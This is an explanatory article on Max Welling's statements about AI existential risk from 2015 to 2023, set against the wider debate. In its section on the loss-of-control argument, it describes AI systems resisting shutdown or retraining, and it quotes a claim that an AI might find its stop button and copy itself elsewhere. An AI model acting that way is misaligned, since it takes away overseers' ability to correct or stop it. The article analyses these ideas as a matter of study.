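# Max Welling's public statements on existential and catastrophic risk from AI

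## Who Max Welling is and what the dispute over AI risk is about

Max Welling (born 1968) is a Dutch computer scientist, professor of machine learning at the University of Amsterdam and a co-founder of CuspAI, a company that uses AI to search for new materials. Since 2015 he has made a few, mostly short public statements on whether AI could cause a catastrophe or even end humanity's future. Researchers in his field disagree sharply on this question. Understanding his statements requires knowing who he worked for at the time and what exactly the dispute is about.

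### Career and employers

Welling trained as a physicist and received his doctorate from Utrecht University in 1998 with a thesis on quantum gravity. His supervisor, Gerard 't Hooft, won the Nobel Prize in Physics a year later. According to *Max Welling*, a biography on the site of the machine-learning podcast TWIML AI, Welling then changed fields and did postdoctoral research, first with Pietro Perona at Caltech and then with Geoffrey Hinton at University College London and the University of Toronto. Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, has since become one of the best-known scientists to warn of extinction from AI, but his views are not evidence of Welling's.

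In January 2013, the University of Amsterdam appointed Welling professor of machine learning (University of Amsterdam, *Dr M. Welling professor of Machine Learning*, 2013). He had by then held a post at the University of California, Irvine, for ten years. Later in 2013, he and Durk Kingma, one of his doctoral students according to Amsterdam Science Park, introduced the variational autoencoder. This is a neural network that learns to compress data such as images into a short list of uncertain numbers and to turn such lists back into data, so it can also generate new examples. In March 2026, Welling received the Dutch AI Award, whose jury counted his papers among the most cited in machine learning (University of Amsterdam, *Dutch AI Award for Max Welling*, 2026).

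He has kept the Amsterdam chair ever since, so he was a professor when he made all his statements about AI risk, but he has also worked in industry. In 2013 he co-founded Scyfer, a small firm that built AI systems for businesses, though his January 2015 note, *The Perils of Artificial Intelligence and Big Data*, gave only the university as his affiliation (Welling, 2015). The American chipmaker Qualcomm bought Scyfer in August 2017 and announced that Welling would stay on as professor (Qualcomm, 2017). He joined Qualcomm, where he became a vice president, and was working there when he made his remarks of 2018 and 2019.

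In September 2021 Welling moved to Microsoft Research to head a new laboratory for molecular simulation (University of Amsterdam, *Max Welling will lead new Microsoft Research Lab in Amsterdam*, 2021). A 2023 biographical page from the University of Stuttgart, *Max Welling*, still lists Microsoft as his second employer. It is unclear when he left, so he may or may not have been at Microsoft when he made any statements in the last months of 2023. He had founded CuspAI with the chemist Chad Edwards by June 2024, when Fortune (2024) reported its launch. In July 2026 CuspAI confirmed a $450 million funding round at a $2.6 billion valuation (Dina, *CuspAI signs up Nvidia and Meta for AI materials push*, 2026).

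As a founder whose company sells the benefits of AI, Welling has a commercial reason to emphasize them. That is a reason to read his statements with care, though it doesn't prove they are insincere. The setting of a statement can matter as much as the speaker's financial interest. In *Dr. Max Welling on how AI will impact the world* (2018), an interview that Qualcomm edited and published on its own site, the interviewer remarked that AI makes many people nervous and gave job loss as the example. Welling replied that he expected disruption in the short run and new opportunities in the long run. He wasn't asked about extinction, so the fact that he didn't mention it is not evidence of what he thought about it.

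### What the terms mean

An existential risk is the risk that humanity dies out or permanently loses its ability to shape its future. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) quotes the philosopher Toby Ord's similar definition, "a risk that threatens the destruction of humanity's longterm potential." A catastrophic risk is the risk of harm on a very large scale that humanity would survive and could recover from. For example, a pandemic that killed a tenth of the world's population would be catastrophic but not existential.

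Misuse and loss of control are two routes to such harm that come up repeatedly. Misuse is harm done by people who use an AI system as a tool. For example, researchers showed in 2022 that a model for designing medicines could also design biochemical weapons, a case that the Future of Life Institute's *FAQs about FLI's Open Letter* (2023) cites. Technology that serves both beneficial and harmful ends is called dual-use. Loss of control is a situation in which people can no longer correct or stop an AI system that acts against their interests. The harm then comes from the system's own aims, so it could arise even if all its users meant well.

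Researchers have not agreed on one definition of loss of control. *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025), a research agenda from an international meeting, applies the term to advanced systems that operate outside human control "with no clear path to regaining control", and includes cases in which people hand over control passively. Other definitions are based on lost oversight or on deliberate scheming by the system, and *Reframing AI Loss of Control* (2026) objects that they leave "control" undefined. People who disagree about whether loss of control is likely may therefore have different events in mind.

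Three more terms describe how capable AI might become. Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI with broad ability rather than skill at a single task. Speakers differ on how broad and how good that ability must be. Welling used the term for human-level intelligence in 2019 and, more loosely, for a broad form of intelligence in 2023. Superintelligence is AI that surpasses people in every aspect of intelligence. The singularity, an idea popularized by the American inventor Ray Kurzweil, is a supposed point at which AI improves itself so fast that humans can no longer control progress. In Welling's 2015 paraphrase, technology then "propels itself so fast that it literally explodes". One can believe in AGI without believing in a singularity, since human-level systems might improve slowly.

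### The argument for loss of control

The argument starts by supposing that developers build a system more capable than people in the fields that confer power, such as science, computer security and persuasion. Capability alone would not make the system dangerous. A chess program outplays every human but threatens nobody, because it only plays chess. The philosopher Joe Carlsmith therefore adds two conditions. The system must make plans and act on them, and it must have what he calls strategic awareness, roughly an accurate picture of how gaining or losing power over people would affect its plans. *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (2026) includes his analysis among those it reviews.

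Next, the system's aims differ from those its developers intended. An "aim" here is any outcome the system's behaviour steers toward, so the argument does not require feelings or consciousness. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) describes alignment as ensuring that AI systems do what people want and keep doing so as they become more capable. This is hard because developers train a modern system by rewarding or penalising what it does, rather than writing its aims into it directly. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* identifies the human evaluators as the weak point. They have so far been able to spot and penalise bad behaviour, but once a system's work is too advanced for them to judge, they may reward whatever looks good to them. The researcher Ajeya Cotra has argued that, without specific countermeasures, the most straightforward way of developing advanced AI would probably end in loss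 of control.

The system then resists correction. Being switched off or retrained would keep it from reaching almost any aim, so a system that plans well has a reason to stop people from interfering, even if nobody gave it a wish to survive. Of the steps in the argument, this is the easiest to test by experiment, and *The Singapore Consensus* distinguishes between measuring whether a system can undermine human control and measuring how often and why it does so when it can. It also mentions evidence that systems of the time had used limited abilities of this kind in certain scenarios. It quotes the first International AI Safety Report, a large expert assessment from early 2025, which found broad consensus that AI then lacked the capabilities for a real loss of control. According to Inside Privacy's *International AI Safety Report 2026 Examines AI Capabilities, Risks, and Safeguards*, however,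 the 2026 edition allows that current systems may show early signs of such capabilities.

The last step in the argument is that people cannot undo the outcome. Without this step, the argument supports at most a catastrophic risk, because people who manage to shut down the system after a disaster still have a future. Regaining control could be expensive or even impossible, according to the 2026 report as summarised by ASIS International, an association of security professionals. The philosopher Leonard Dung goes further and argues from four premises of his own that AI will permanently disempower humanity by 2100.

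Every step has to happen, so the overall probability is the product of each step's probability given the earlier ones. Someone who gives each of the four steps 90 per cent gets about 66 per cent overall, while someone who gives each 50 per cent gets about 6 per cent. Fairly modest disagreements about the steps can therefore make people look as if they are in opposite camps. This calculation covers only one route to losing control. People may also lose control without any system resisting them, if they gradually hand decisions to machines and cannot take them back.

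### Objections and replies

Many critics reply that the whole chain is speculation. Bareis, Ackerl and Heil (2026) reviewed 81 peer-reviewed papers on existential risk from AI and found bold claims with little support and a habit of describing AI in human terms. Many of the papers tied loss of control to consciousness, sentience or similar inner states. Bareis and colleagues think such futures cannot be proved or disproved, only judged more or less plausible.

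This seems a fair criticism of those papers. It is weaker against the more careful form of the argument, which assumes that an AI can plan and has misdirected aims, but not that it has an inner life. The sample is also limited, because the three researchers searched two academic indexes in September 2024, and they note that work outside peer review dominates this debate. Carlsmith's analysis, for example, first circulated as a preprint.

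Defenders have another reply to the demand for a concrete scenario. People who played Deep Blue, IBM's chess computer, could expect to lose without being able to say which moves would beat them. *The AI Risk Spectrum* calls this Vingean uncertainty and uses it to explain why stories about misaligned AI stay vague. This is a good point, but if vague stories are to be expected, they cannot count in the argument's favour either, so evidence will have to come from tests of actual systems.

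Other sceptics accept the general picture but dispute the step about resistance. *Why They Disagree* (2025), a study that breaks speakers' opinions on AI risk into chains of reasoning, records four speakers who held that people can oversee AI and unplug it if necessary. Two expected rival AI systems to keep one another in check. Three argued that existential risk would come from losing control of AI, not from intelligence itself, and that it is avoidable because people can keep control. These three agree with people worried about AI risk that losing control would be dangerous, and differ only on whether it will happen. The study shows what reasons people give, but its numbers are too small to show much about how common those reasons are.

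A separate objection, made by critics whom Bareis and colleagues cite, is that talk of uncontrollable AI takes research effort, regulation and money away from present problems, including the market power of large technology companies, society's dependence on privately owned infrastructure, and AI-supported policing of vulnerable groups. The usual reply is that people can work on both. The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on large-scale risks from technology, lists discrimination, misinformation and concentrated economic power among the harms it also wants addressed, and says that these are "not mutually exclusive challenges".

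That reply shows that a person can consistently care about both, but legislators with limited time may still not act on both. Bareis and colleagues show that the extinction theme reached Ursula von der Leyen, president of the European Commission, who took it up in a speech in September 2023. To support the objection, one would also have to show that some measure against present harms lost out as a result.

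### The two appeals of 2023

Two short texts brought this dispute to a wide public within ten weeks, and people often confuse them. The Future of Life Institute's pause letter, *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023), dated 22 March, called on all AI laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model, for at least six months. The pause was to be public and verifiable, and governments were to impose it if the laboratories would not agree. During the pause, developers and outside experts were to write shared safety protocols. The signatories also wanted new regulators, liability for harm caused by AI and public money for safety research. They did not ask for a stop to AI research in general. Their concerns included propaganda and job losses as well as the loss of control of civilisation.

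The Center for AI Safety's *Statement on AI Risk* followed on 30 May. It says in a single sentence that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority, alongside pandemics and nuclear war. It does not call for a halt or give a date or probability. The Center, a non-profit in San Francisco, wanted to make it easier for experts to voice such worries and to let them see how many others shared them. Hinton and the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic were among the signatories, according to the Center for AI Safety's *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023).

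The pause letter proposed a measure and the extinction statement proposed a ranking of problems, so a person could support the halt out of worry about propaganda while thinking extinction far-fetched, or rank extinction high and consider a six-month halt useless. A signature on the letter is limited evidence of a person's views, since the Future of Life Institute conceded that not all signatories fully agreed with it and that pranksters had added some false names early on. A missing name is even weaker evidence. The letter's PDF names only a sample of the more than 27,000 signatories, so the absence of Welling's name there does not show that he didn't sign.

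Welling's employer at the time, Microsoft, is also weak evidence of his views on AI risk. It had invested billions of dollars in OpenAI, so it had an obvious interest in whether the pause letter succeeded. But its chief technology officer, Kevin Scott, and its chief scientific officer, Eric Horvitz, both signed the extinction statement.

### Three questions to keep apart

Much of the confusion in this debate comes from treating three questions as one. The first is whether an existential catastrophe from AI is possible at all. Some of the critics in the review by Bareis and colleagues say it isn't, or at least that the assumption has no scientific basis. The second is how likely it is, and how near. Even specialists disagree widely on this. According to ASIS International's summary of the 2026 safety report, some experts consider loss of control implausible, while others think it is likely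 enough to worry about. The third is how much priority the danger deserves compared with everything else that needs money and attention.

These answers only loosely constrain one another. Anyone who thinks the catastrophe impossible will give it no priority. But someone who thinks it very unlikely may still want a great deal of work on it because the loss would be so large, and someone who thinks it fairly likely may see little use in working on it now if it is many decades away. The extinction statement is about priority. It presupposes that extinction is possible but gives no estimate of the odds. People who give the danger high priority also disagree about the remedy. In 2025 the Future of Life Institute went well beyond a six-month halt and called for a prohibition on developing superintelligence until there is strong public support and broad scientific consensus that it can be done safely.

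Short public remarks seldom cover all three. For example, a researcher who says that machines are not about to take over is talking about how soon it might happen, and may or may not think it could happen one day.

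## What he said before ChatGPT, 2015 to 2022

Welling's earliest known statement on the subject is a note dated 31 January 2015, *The Perils of Artificial Intelligence and Big Data*. It has four paragraphs and a reading list, and looks like a handout for a discussion. He asks fifteen questions and answers almost none of them. Over the next few years he said more about how close human-level AI was and how people might abuse the technology. No known text or transcript from before ChatGPT contains his answer to the note's largest question, whether AI will seriously threaten humanity.

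### The note of January 2015

Welling begins by claiming that as technology becomes more powerful, its good and bad effects both grow. His examples are the axe, which let people cut down trees and kill each other more efficiently, and nuclear fission, which led to power plants and bombs. These are examples of dual use and fit loss of control poorly, since an axe has no aims of its own.

Yet Welling then turns to machines that surpass their makers. He mentions "a certain perception among eminent people", naming Elon Musk, Bill Gates and Stephen Hawking, that AI would soon endanger mankind, and he describes Kurzweil's singularity. He asks whether we need to worry about the singularity, whether AI will pose a serious threat even without one, when that might happen, and what an uncontrolled acceleration of AI would require. The second question was sensible, because the argument for loss of control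 doesn't depend on a singularity.

In the next paragraph, Welling discusses an open letter that the Future of Life Institute had published that month. He asks whether AI researchers must now change their research agendas, and whether signing implies agreement that AI is "a potential and immediate danger to society". Going by the letter's wording, signing doesn't imply this, because the institute asked people to endorse research on making AI robust and beneficial as "important and timely", which someone could do without believing in any immediate danger.

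He does assert that AI can do serious harm in the arms industry, and he asks whether researchers should refuse grants from DARPA, the American military's research agency, and similar bodies. This was a practical question for him. His biography in Science and Cocktails' *Artificial Intelligence, Opportunity or Threat?* (2019), the announcement of a later talk, lists a grant he had received from a US Office of Naval Research programme. The biography doesn't date the grant, so it doesn't show how he answered the question.

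The other half of the note is about personal data. Welling thinks that supposedly anonymous datasets do not protect privacy at all. He cites Latanya Sweeney, who around 2000 identified the health records of the governor of Massachusetts by combining anonymised medical data with public voting records. But he also thinks strict privacy rules might hold back personalised medicine or the search for terrorists, and he asks where the right balance lies. He wonders whether people who say they have nothing to hide are naive, and whether we would be comfortable with Facebook understanding what drives us better than we do.

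Welling comes closest to taking a side when he discusses insurance. An insurer that charges customers with a low predicted risk less in effect charges everyone else more. He finds it reasonable for car insurers to consider driving behaviour, but "a lot less reasonable" for health insurers to use genetic information.

### What "more realistic" can and cannot show

In the sentence that joins the two halves of the note, Welling writes that researchers should also think about "more realistic short term threats to our society", besides "the rise of the machines". This is the best evidence of how he ranked the dangers in 2015, and it most naturally means that he considered a machine takeover less realistic than the loss of privacy. "Rise of the machines" is also the subtitle of a *Terminator* film, so the phrase sounds slightly mocking.

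The words "short term" weaken that reading. He may have meant only that a takeover was unrealistic in the near future, which would leave open what he expected in fifty years. By writing "besides" and "also", he still included the takeover among the things to discuss. The sentence is some evidence of how likely or how near he thought the danger was, but no evidence that he thought it impossible and little evidence of how much priority he would have given it.

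The reading list weakly supports the same conclusion. Of the five items on the dangers of AI, two appear sceptical, judging by their web addresses. One is about robots not conquering humanity, and the other is about AI researchers knowing better than Bill Gates. But the list also includes the Future of Life Institute's letter, and people often choose discussion readings for their opposing views.

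### Whether he signed the open letters

Welling doesn't say in the note whether he had signed the letter he was discussing, and his signature is unconfirmed. CSER's *Open Letter for Robust AI Research* (2015), a news item from a Cambridge centre that studies existential risk, counted more than 70 signatories on 11 January, among them Hawking, Musk and the founders of Google DeepMind. The total later passed 8,000. His question about what "we" agree to by signing could have come from someone who had signed, someone who was hesitating or someone who was just leading a discussion.

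His signature is also unconfirmed on the institute's second letter of 2015, which called for a ban on offensive autonomous weapons beyond meaningful human control. That letter is relevant to his remark about the arms industry, but it was about an arms race between states, so even if he signed it, that would reveal little about his view of extinction risk from AI.

In August 2017, founders of AI and robotics companies warned in a related appeal, Stop Killer Robots' *An Open Letter to the United Nations Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons* (2017), that autonomous weapons could become the third revolution in warfare. This appeal does have a complete list of signatories, which includes founders of three Dutch companies. Neither Welling nor his company Scyfer is on it, but Qualcomm bought Scyfer that same month, and there is no sign that anyone asked him to sign.

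### Lectures and a panel

Welling (2015) joked about fear of AI in another document from that year, a set of lecture slides titled *Big Data & Deep Learning*. He concluded that large datasets, faster computers and deep learning were changing AI so much "that people are getting scared", and advised his audience to jump on the bandwagon.

An earlier slide in the same lecture shows neural networks growing from a size of about ten in 1943 to about a billion in 2013, apparently counted in connections, and reaching the capacity of the human brain, a hundred trillion, between 2030 and 2050. That is a hundred-thousandfold increase from 2013. Networks would have to double in size every year to get there by 2030, or about every 27 months to get there by 2050. The forecast is only about size. A network as large as a brain need not be as intelligent as one, and nothing on the slide suggests that it would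 be.

In July 2015 Welling moderated a panel on the future of deep learning at a machine-learning conference. *Brief Summary of the Panel Discussion at DL Workshop @ICML 2015* (Cho, 2015) records the six panellists' views on the fear of AI. Kevin Murphy of Google called it a huge distraction from problems such as climate change and inequality, and Yoshua Bengio and Yann LeCun agreed that the speculation had to stop. Demis Hassabis of DeepMind, who signed the extinction statement eight years later, wanted people to be ready for the future but not afraid of it. Cho, who had little paper for notes and wrote the summary on the flight home, attributes no opinion to Welling. The panel shows that prominent researchers were openly dismissing the subject at the time, so the open questions in Welling's note look fairly receptive by comparison.

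His public talks of the following years are harder to use, because the evidence for them consists of announcements written by the organisers:

- In 2016 the Dutch public broadcaster VPRO had the writer Jelle Brandt Corstius talk to him at length about artificial intelligence. The announcement, VPRO's *Het Marathoninterview*, also mentions a lecture planned for 12 June at Paradiso in Amsterdam, "The empathic machine", on when machines will really understand us. Neither event seems to have left an easily findable recording or report.
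- In November 2016 he lectured at the University of Twente, which told its audience that a universal intelligent machine was "still a long way off". Those are the university's words, though he later said much the same himself.
- On 8 April 2019 he spoke in Amsterdam on "Artificial Intelligence, Opportunity or Threat?". Science and Cocktails, the organiser, asked in its announcement whether AI threatens "our very existence" and whether we should fear killer robots, alongside questions about jobs, discrimination, privacy and democracy.

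The 2019 announcement is the only one that mentions a threat to humanity's existence. It led readers to expect that Welling would address the question, but it doesn't indicate his answer. The organiser promised only that the talk would better equip people to form their own opinion.

### Human-level AI: possible but "very far away"

Welling's clearest statement from these years on how far AI might go comes from *A Conversation with Max Welling*, a long interview with Byron Reese on the podcast Voices in AI. The episode is undated, but Welling was at Qualcomm and his biography mentions a 2018 conference, so they recorded it between 2018 and 2021. When Reese asked whether anything stood in the way of a computer becoming a general intelligence, Welling saw no obstacle in principle. He argued that a human being is an information-processing system that senses, computes and acts, and he saw no reason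 why a machine couldn't do the same. He thought computers could eventually be much more creative than people. But he also said, without giving a number of years, that people often overestimate how close this is and that "we are very far away".

This commits him to the first step of the argument for loss of control, that machines could one day match or surpass people. He also defined intelligence as processing information to reach a goal, and added that an artificial system's goal could be very different from the survival and reproduction that evolution gave us. Someone worried about loss of control would then ask what happens if a very capable system has the wrong goal, but neither Reese nor Welling raised that question.

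When Welling spoke of "very distant future science fiction philosophy" in the conversation, he was answering a question about robots that suffer, not existential risk. He agreed that such a robot might deserve rights, as dogs do, and suggested building robots that don't suffer.

He explained why he thought human-level AI was far off in an August 2019 essay with Frank van Harmelen, a Dutch professor who works on machine reasoning. In *Kunstmatige Intelligentie en de Economie*, they argue that deep learning does very well on narrow tasks with plenty of data, but generalises to new situations much less well than people do. For example, a system that has learned to recognise melanomas on white skin can fail completely on dark skin. They think better generalisation will probably require systems that can reason about cause and effect as well as recognise patterns.

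The two then define artificial general intelligence as systems whose intelligent behaviour equals that of humans, a stricter definition than Welling gave in 2023. They also define superintelligence in one sentence and never return to it. They mention AGI once more, to say that AI can affect the economy before AGI exists, since existing methods were already changing hospitals, shops, farming and transport. They do not say when AGI might arrive or whether it would be dangerous.

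Two professors wrote the essay to argue for public investment in Dutch AI, above all in university researchers, and they present it as their opinion, not as the result of objective research. They don't mention human extinction, but the topic would have been out of place in such an essay, so its absence doesn't show what either of them believed.

Welling repeated his view in *Innovating with AI in healthcare*, an article for the Rathenau Institute, a Dutch institute that studies technology and society. He points out that people can picture an elephant cycling on the moon because they can combine three concepts they already have, while an algorithm has difficulty doing so. He nevertheless sees no reason why AI "can't eventually become as smart as a human being". The article is undated. It is the eleventh in a series whose fourth part, *Responsible AI in healthcare* by van Oosteren (2020), appeared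 in March 2020, and Welling refers to the corona crisis, so his article is probably from later that year.

### Abuse and how to prevent it

When Welling talked about danger in these years, he mostly meant misuse. On the podcast he again used the example of an axe, which can build houses or be used in war, and said that tools were becoming more powerful, so people had to be really careful with them. When Voices in AI asked whether he was optimistic, he said he was, but not naively so, because "if it can be abused, it will be abused". He thought certain governments were already doing this. The largest harm he described was an attacker hacking self-driving cars to make them all drive into a tree at the same moment.

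As a remedy, he said developers should make sure before they deploy a system that it is safe and private and that nobody can abuse it. Taken literally, this is stricter than most proposals for regulating AI. It also fits badly with his axe analogy, since nobody can make an axe that is useless as a weapon. He was speaking off the cuff at the end of an hour's conversation, so this is probably better read as a call for caution than as a worked-out rule.

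In September 2020 he named other worries in *AI Technology for People*, a Dutch New Scientist special commissioned by a coalition of Amsterdam institutions, including his university. Asked what AI would change in the next ten years, Welling said he expected self-driving cars, conversational chatbots, medical diagnosis by machine, and glasses or contact lenses in place of phones. He asked how to protect privacy, how to keep large companies from being the only ones to profit, and how to prevent manipulation, since others could exploit human weaknesses to reach their goals. A year earlier, he and van Harmelen had presented recommendation algorithms mainly as a help with difficult decisions. He had little reason to bring up extinction, since the question covered only ten years and he thought human-level AI was "very far away".

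In the Rathenau Institute article, Welling also comes close to answering his 2015 question about research agendas. He says he works on the mathematics of algorithms and doesn't consider an ethical assessment relevant at that stage. In his view, ethical questions begin when somebody applies the method, and ethics committees, lawyers, sociologists and philosophers should then have a say. He is willing to help with safety at that point. He also wants flexible laws and a system of certificates based on thorough testing, so that people can trust an algorithm without fully understanding it.

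This is a reasonable division of labour for a program that reads lung scans. It would work less well for a system with broad abilities, which has no single application for a committee to examine and might be dangerous before anyone has sold it. Welling's melanoma example also shows that a system can pass every test on familiar cases and fail on new ones. But he was writing about healthcare, and nothing in the article suggests that he meant the rule to cover human-level AI.

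His remaining podcast appearances from the period were technical. The description of TWIML AI's *Gauge Equivariant CNNs, Generative Models, and the Future of AI*, from May 2019, mentions his research and the relative importance of models, data and computing power. His January 2021 episode of Machine Learning Street Talk runs for more than two and a half hours. Its chapter list includes about three minutes on generative models and GPT-3, a forerunner of the model behind ChatGPT, but no chapter on risk. He may have said more on social media, since he told Reese that he tweeted little but posted on Facebook now and then.

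## What he said in the year after ChatGPT, 2023

OpenAI released ChatGPT on 30 November 2022. Two weeks later Welling was a guest on De Technoloog, a technology programme on the Dutch radio station BNR, in an episode about AI in physics. ivy.fm's incomplete index, *Podcast appearances and mentions of max welling*, lists no other episode with him until July 2024. The best evidence of what he thought of ChatGPT in 2023 is therefore two sets of lecture slides in Dutch, both titled "Generative AI" and intended for people who work in finance. In both he called ChatGPT a form of AGI. He also listed some dangers, but wrote nothing about human extinction or loss of control.

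### Two lectures for investors

Welling's *Generative AI* for Investment Officer, a news outlet for investment professionals, appears from its web address to date from October 2023. His lecture of the same title is in a 2023 folder on the website of CFA Society Netherlands, an association of investment analysts. Its exact date is unconfirmed, and it is unclear which came first.

Many of the slides are the same. He explains how neural networks learn. The recent successes he presents are ChatGPT, image generators and AlphaFold, Google DeepMind's program for predicting the shapes of proteins. In both lectures he then writes that ChatGPT is a "game changer" and not a "statistical parrot". The second phrase refers to "stochastic parrot", a term that the linguist Emily Bender and her co-authors made popular in 2021 to describe language models as stringing likely words together without understanding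 them. The slides don't include his reasons for rejecting that description.

Welling wrote in Investment Officer that the dangers of AI are hard to foresee, and he named no specific one. He proposed a rapid response team but didn't specify who would be on it or what it could do. He also wrote that banning nothing and banning everything would both be bad for the Netherlands, and that the rules should depend on how risky each application is. The EU's AI Act, which was still under negotiation, has the same basic idea.

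His rejection of a total ban doesn't show that he opposed the pause letter, whose signatories asked only for a temporary halt. The rest of the lecture suggests that he worried about the Netherlands falling behind. He put the cost of a large model at €10 million to €100 million, asked whether Europe could compete, and wanted the country to concentrate its resources in a "CERN for AI", named after the European physics laboratory. Since he wanted more computing power for AI at home, he seems unlikely to have favoured a halt, but he could have wanted both, because such a laboratory could also do safety research.

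Regulating applications is close to what Welling had proposed for healthcare around 2020. Chatbots are harder to regulate this way because the same model can help one user write a letter and another write malicious code. A rapid response team would partly fill that gap, since it could deal with unforeseen uses. It would help little in an existential catastrophe unless it acted on early warning signs, but Welling may have been thinking of smaller accidents.

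Welling was more concrete in his slides for CFA Society Netherlands. He wrote that AI would transform jobs or take them over, and that deepfakes and fake news "may be bad news for democracy". His remedies were general. He said that regulation must limit the dangers, and that people in finance should anticipate and embrace the changes to their jobs. The rapid response team and the levels of risk don't appear in the slides, but the order of the lectures is unknown, so their absence doesn't show that he had dropped either idea.

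The same lecture has a slide near the end titled "The Singularity", with no other text, so he may have explained the idea, endorsed it or made fun of it. On the slide before it, he asks whether AI will take the audience's jobs. On the next one, he concludes that AI will change the world permanently and that it has dangers and opportunities "like every new technology". He probably didn't predict that AI was about to escape human control, because this would be an odd conclusion to draw straight afterward, but he may have discussed it as a distant risk.

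### Why he called ChatGPT "AGI"

In 2019, Welling and van Harmelen used AGI to mean human-level intelligence. In his interview with Byron Reese, which ivy.fm dates to March of that year, Welling called it "very far away". Compared with the 2023 slides, these remarks make it look as if he went from thinking human-level AI was far off to thinking it had arrived.

But "AGI" had taken on a looser meaning. In both lectures, Welling defines large language models as chatbots that show "a broad form of intelligence", and adds "AGI" in brackets and quotation marks. A system can be broad without being as good as a person at most of what it does. Others were using the term this way at the time, and researchers at Microsoft, his employer, had described GPT-4 in similar terms that March.

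Welling probably didn't think ChatGPT met the 2019 definition. On one slide he asks whether GPT-5, the planned successor to GPT-4, would pass the Turing test, in which a judge has to tell a machine from a human by written conversation. He would have had little reason to ask that if he thought the existing chatbot already equalled people in general. In both lectures he also compares the size of the largest models, about a trillion adjustable numbers, with the roughly 100 trillion connections in a human brain. So he seems to have been willing to use the label "AGI" only because of the looser definition.

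It doesn't explain why he was so impressed. Around 2020 he still thought an algorithm would have difficulty picturing an elephant cycling on the moon. In the 2023 lectures, generating a picture of the prime minister, Mark Rutte, with a hat and sunglasses is a routine example of what generative AI can do. In September 2020 he also expected conversational chatbots within ten years, and ChatGPT appeared after little more than two. So his estimate of what deep learning could do had clearly risen, whatever he meant by AGI.

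Welling gives no date for human-level AI in either lecture that would show whether he also thought it was closer. His figures for network size do allow a rough calculation. In 2015 he had put the largest networks of 2013 at about a billion connections, so his figure of a trillion for 2023 is a thousandfold increase in ten years, or a doubling every year. That is the fast end of his 2015 forecast, and at the same pace networks would match the brain's number of connections around 2030. He doesn't draw this conclusion on the slides. The trillion was a rough figure, because OpenAI had not published the size of GPT-4, and the comparison is only about size.

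Wim Nuijten, director of Eindhoven University of Technology's AI institute, was much more explicit than Welling. About a month after the pause letter, he said in the TU/e interview *No one knows for sure where we are now* that he used to expect AGI in forty or fifty years but now thought it might take fewer than twenty. No comparable statement by Welling from 2023 is known.

A higher estimate of AI's abilities supports only the first step of the argument for loss of control, that AI systems will become very capable. It isn't evidence about whether such systems would have the wrong aims or resist correction, and Welling discusses neither question on his slides.

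### The pause letter and the extinction statement

Welling is not confirmed to have signed either of the two 2023 appeals, and any comments he made on them are hard to find. He may have commented in a Dutch newspaper or on social media.

Some of his colleagues did sign the pause letter. The IT magazine Computable named four signatories from the Netherlands and Belgium, including Christoph Weniger, a physicist at the University of Amsterdam, and Jeroen van den Hoven, a professor of ethics and technology in Delft. The Amsterdam film scholar Amir Vudka also signed, according to filmstudies.nl's *UvA scholars sign open letter*, and explained that "GPT-5 could really be a game changer." Welling called ChatGPT a "game changer" too, but in lectures that were mostly about opportunities, so this doesn't show what he thought of a pause.

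Welling's name doesn't appear in a copy of the Center for AI Safety's online list of signatories to the extinction statement from 31 May, the day after publication. But that copy ends at a button for showing more names, and he could have signed later. The list includes many people he had worked with or near, among them Hinton, Weniger, and Padhraic Smyth and Pierre Baldi of Welling's former university in Irvine. Holger Hoos of Leiden and Robert Duin of Delft also signed.

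Welling probably knew about the statement, given these names. They also show that academics at his university and senior people at Microsoft were free to sign. Whether anybody asked him to is unknown, and he could have had many reasons for not signing, such as a dislike of open letters.

### The Dutch debate around him

Dutch experts disagreed about extinction as sharply as experts elsewhere. Nuijten told TU/e that coming versions of GPT-4 "might have the potential to end life on earth" if the system was really close to AGI. He didn't think GPT-4 itself was that dangerous. *Losgeslagen superintelligentie* (van Heezik, 2023), an article in the weekly De Groene Amsterdammer, reported that Joep Meindertsma, who founded the campaign group Pause AI, thought an AI that could end humanity might exist within a year. The research organisation TNO didn't go that far, but it called for urgent action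 in *Giant AI goes down the European road* (2023), its response to the pause letter.

The computer scientist Felienne Hermans objected in *The robots are coming…* that nobody had offered a realistic scenario for extinction, whereas virologists had long warned of a pandemic like Covid and could explain how it would start. Marleen Stikker, director of the Amsterdam research institute Waag, answered "nonsense" when asked whether people should worry that AI would soon lead a life of its own, according to HUMAN's *Het is tijd om van onze techno-angst af te komen* (2023).

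In his lectures, Welling rejected the parrot comparison, which put him closer to Nuijten, who took GPT-4's abilities very seriously. But he also wanted to regulate applications, a position closer to that of Roel Dobbe of Delft, a critic of the extinction debate. Dobbe told van Heezik that nobody can build safety into an AI system, just as there is no safe atomic bomb or even a safe hammer, because safety depends on how people use a thing in its context. Welling had made a similar comparison with an axe in 2015 and again in his interview with Reese.

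Nuijten would reply that a hammer cannot interfere with its owner. The draft AI Act required a stop button, and Nuijten pointed out that a sufficiently intelligent system might discover the button and put copies of itself elsewhere. If that is possible, rules about applications are not enough. The main thing missing from Welling's slides is whether he thought it was possible. Dobbe held that there was no scientific evidence for extinction risk, and nothing in the slides shows that Welling agreed.

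Existential risk was a contentious topic, as a petition from June 2023 shows. Meindertsma, one of its initiators, told van Heezik that his first draft gave existential risk a larger place. He shifted the emphasis to prejudice, disinformation and privacy because fewer people would have signed otherwise. Waag and the digital rights group Bits of Freedom still refused to sign. Signatures on Dutch appeals from that year are therefore poor evidence of what anyone thought about extinction, and Welling's focus on jobs and deepfakes in front of investors is weak evidence too.

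### A talk in Copenhagen and an interview with Cohere

On 14 November 2023 Welling spoke at a concert hall in Copenhagen about AI and science. The organiser's announcement, Science and Cocktails' *The artificial intelligence in science and the science in artificial intelligence* (2023), describes AI's progress as "incredibly fast, sometimes scary" and chatbots as showing "the first signs" of AGI. These are the organiser's words, though Welling may have supplied them. They are more cautious than his slides, on which he equated ChatGPT with AGI.

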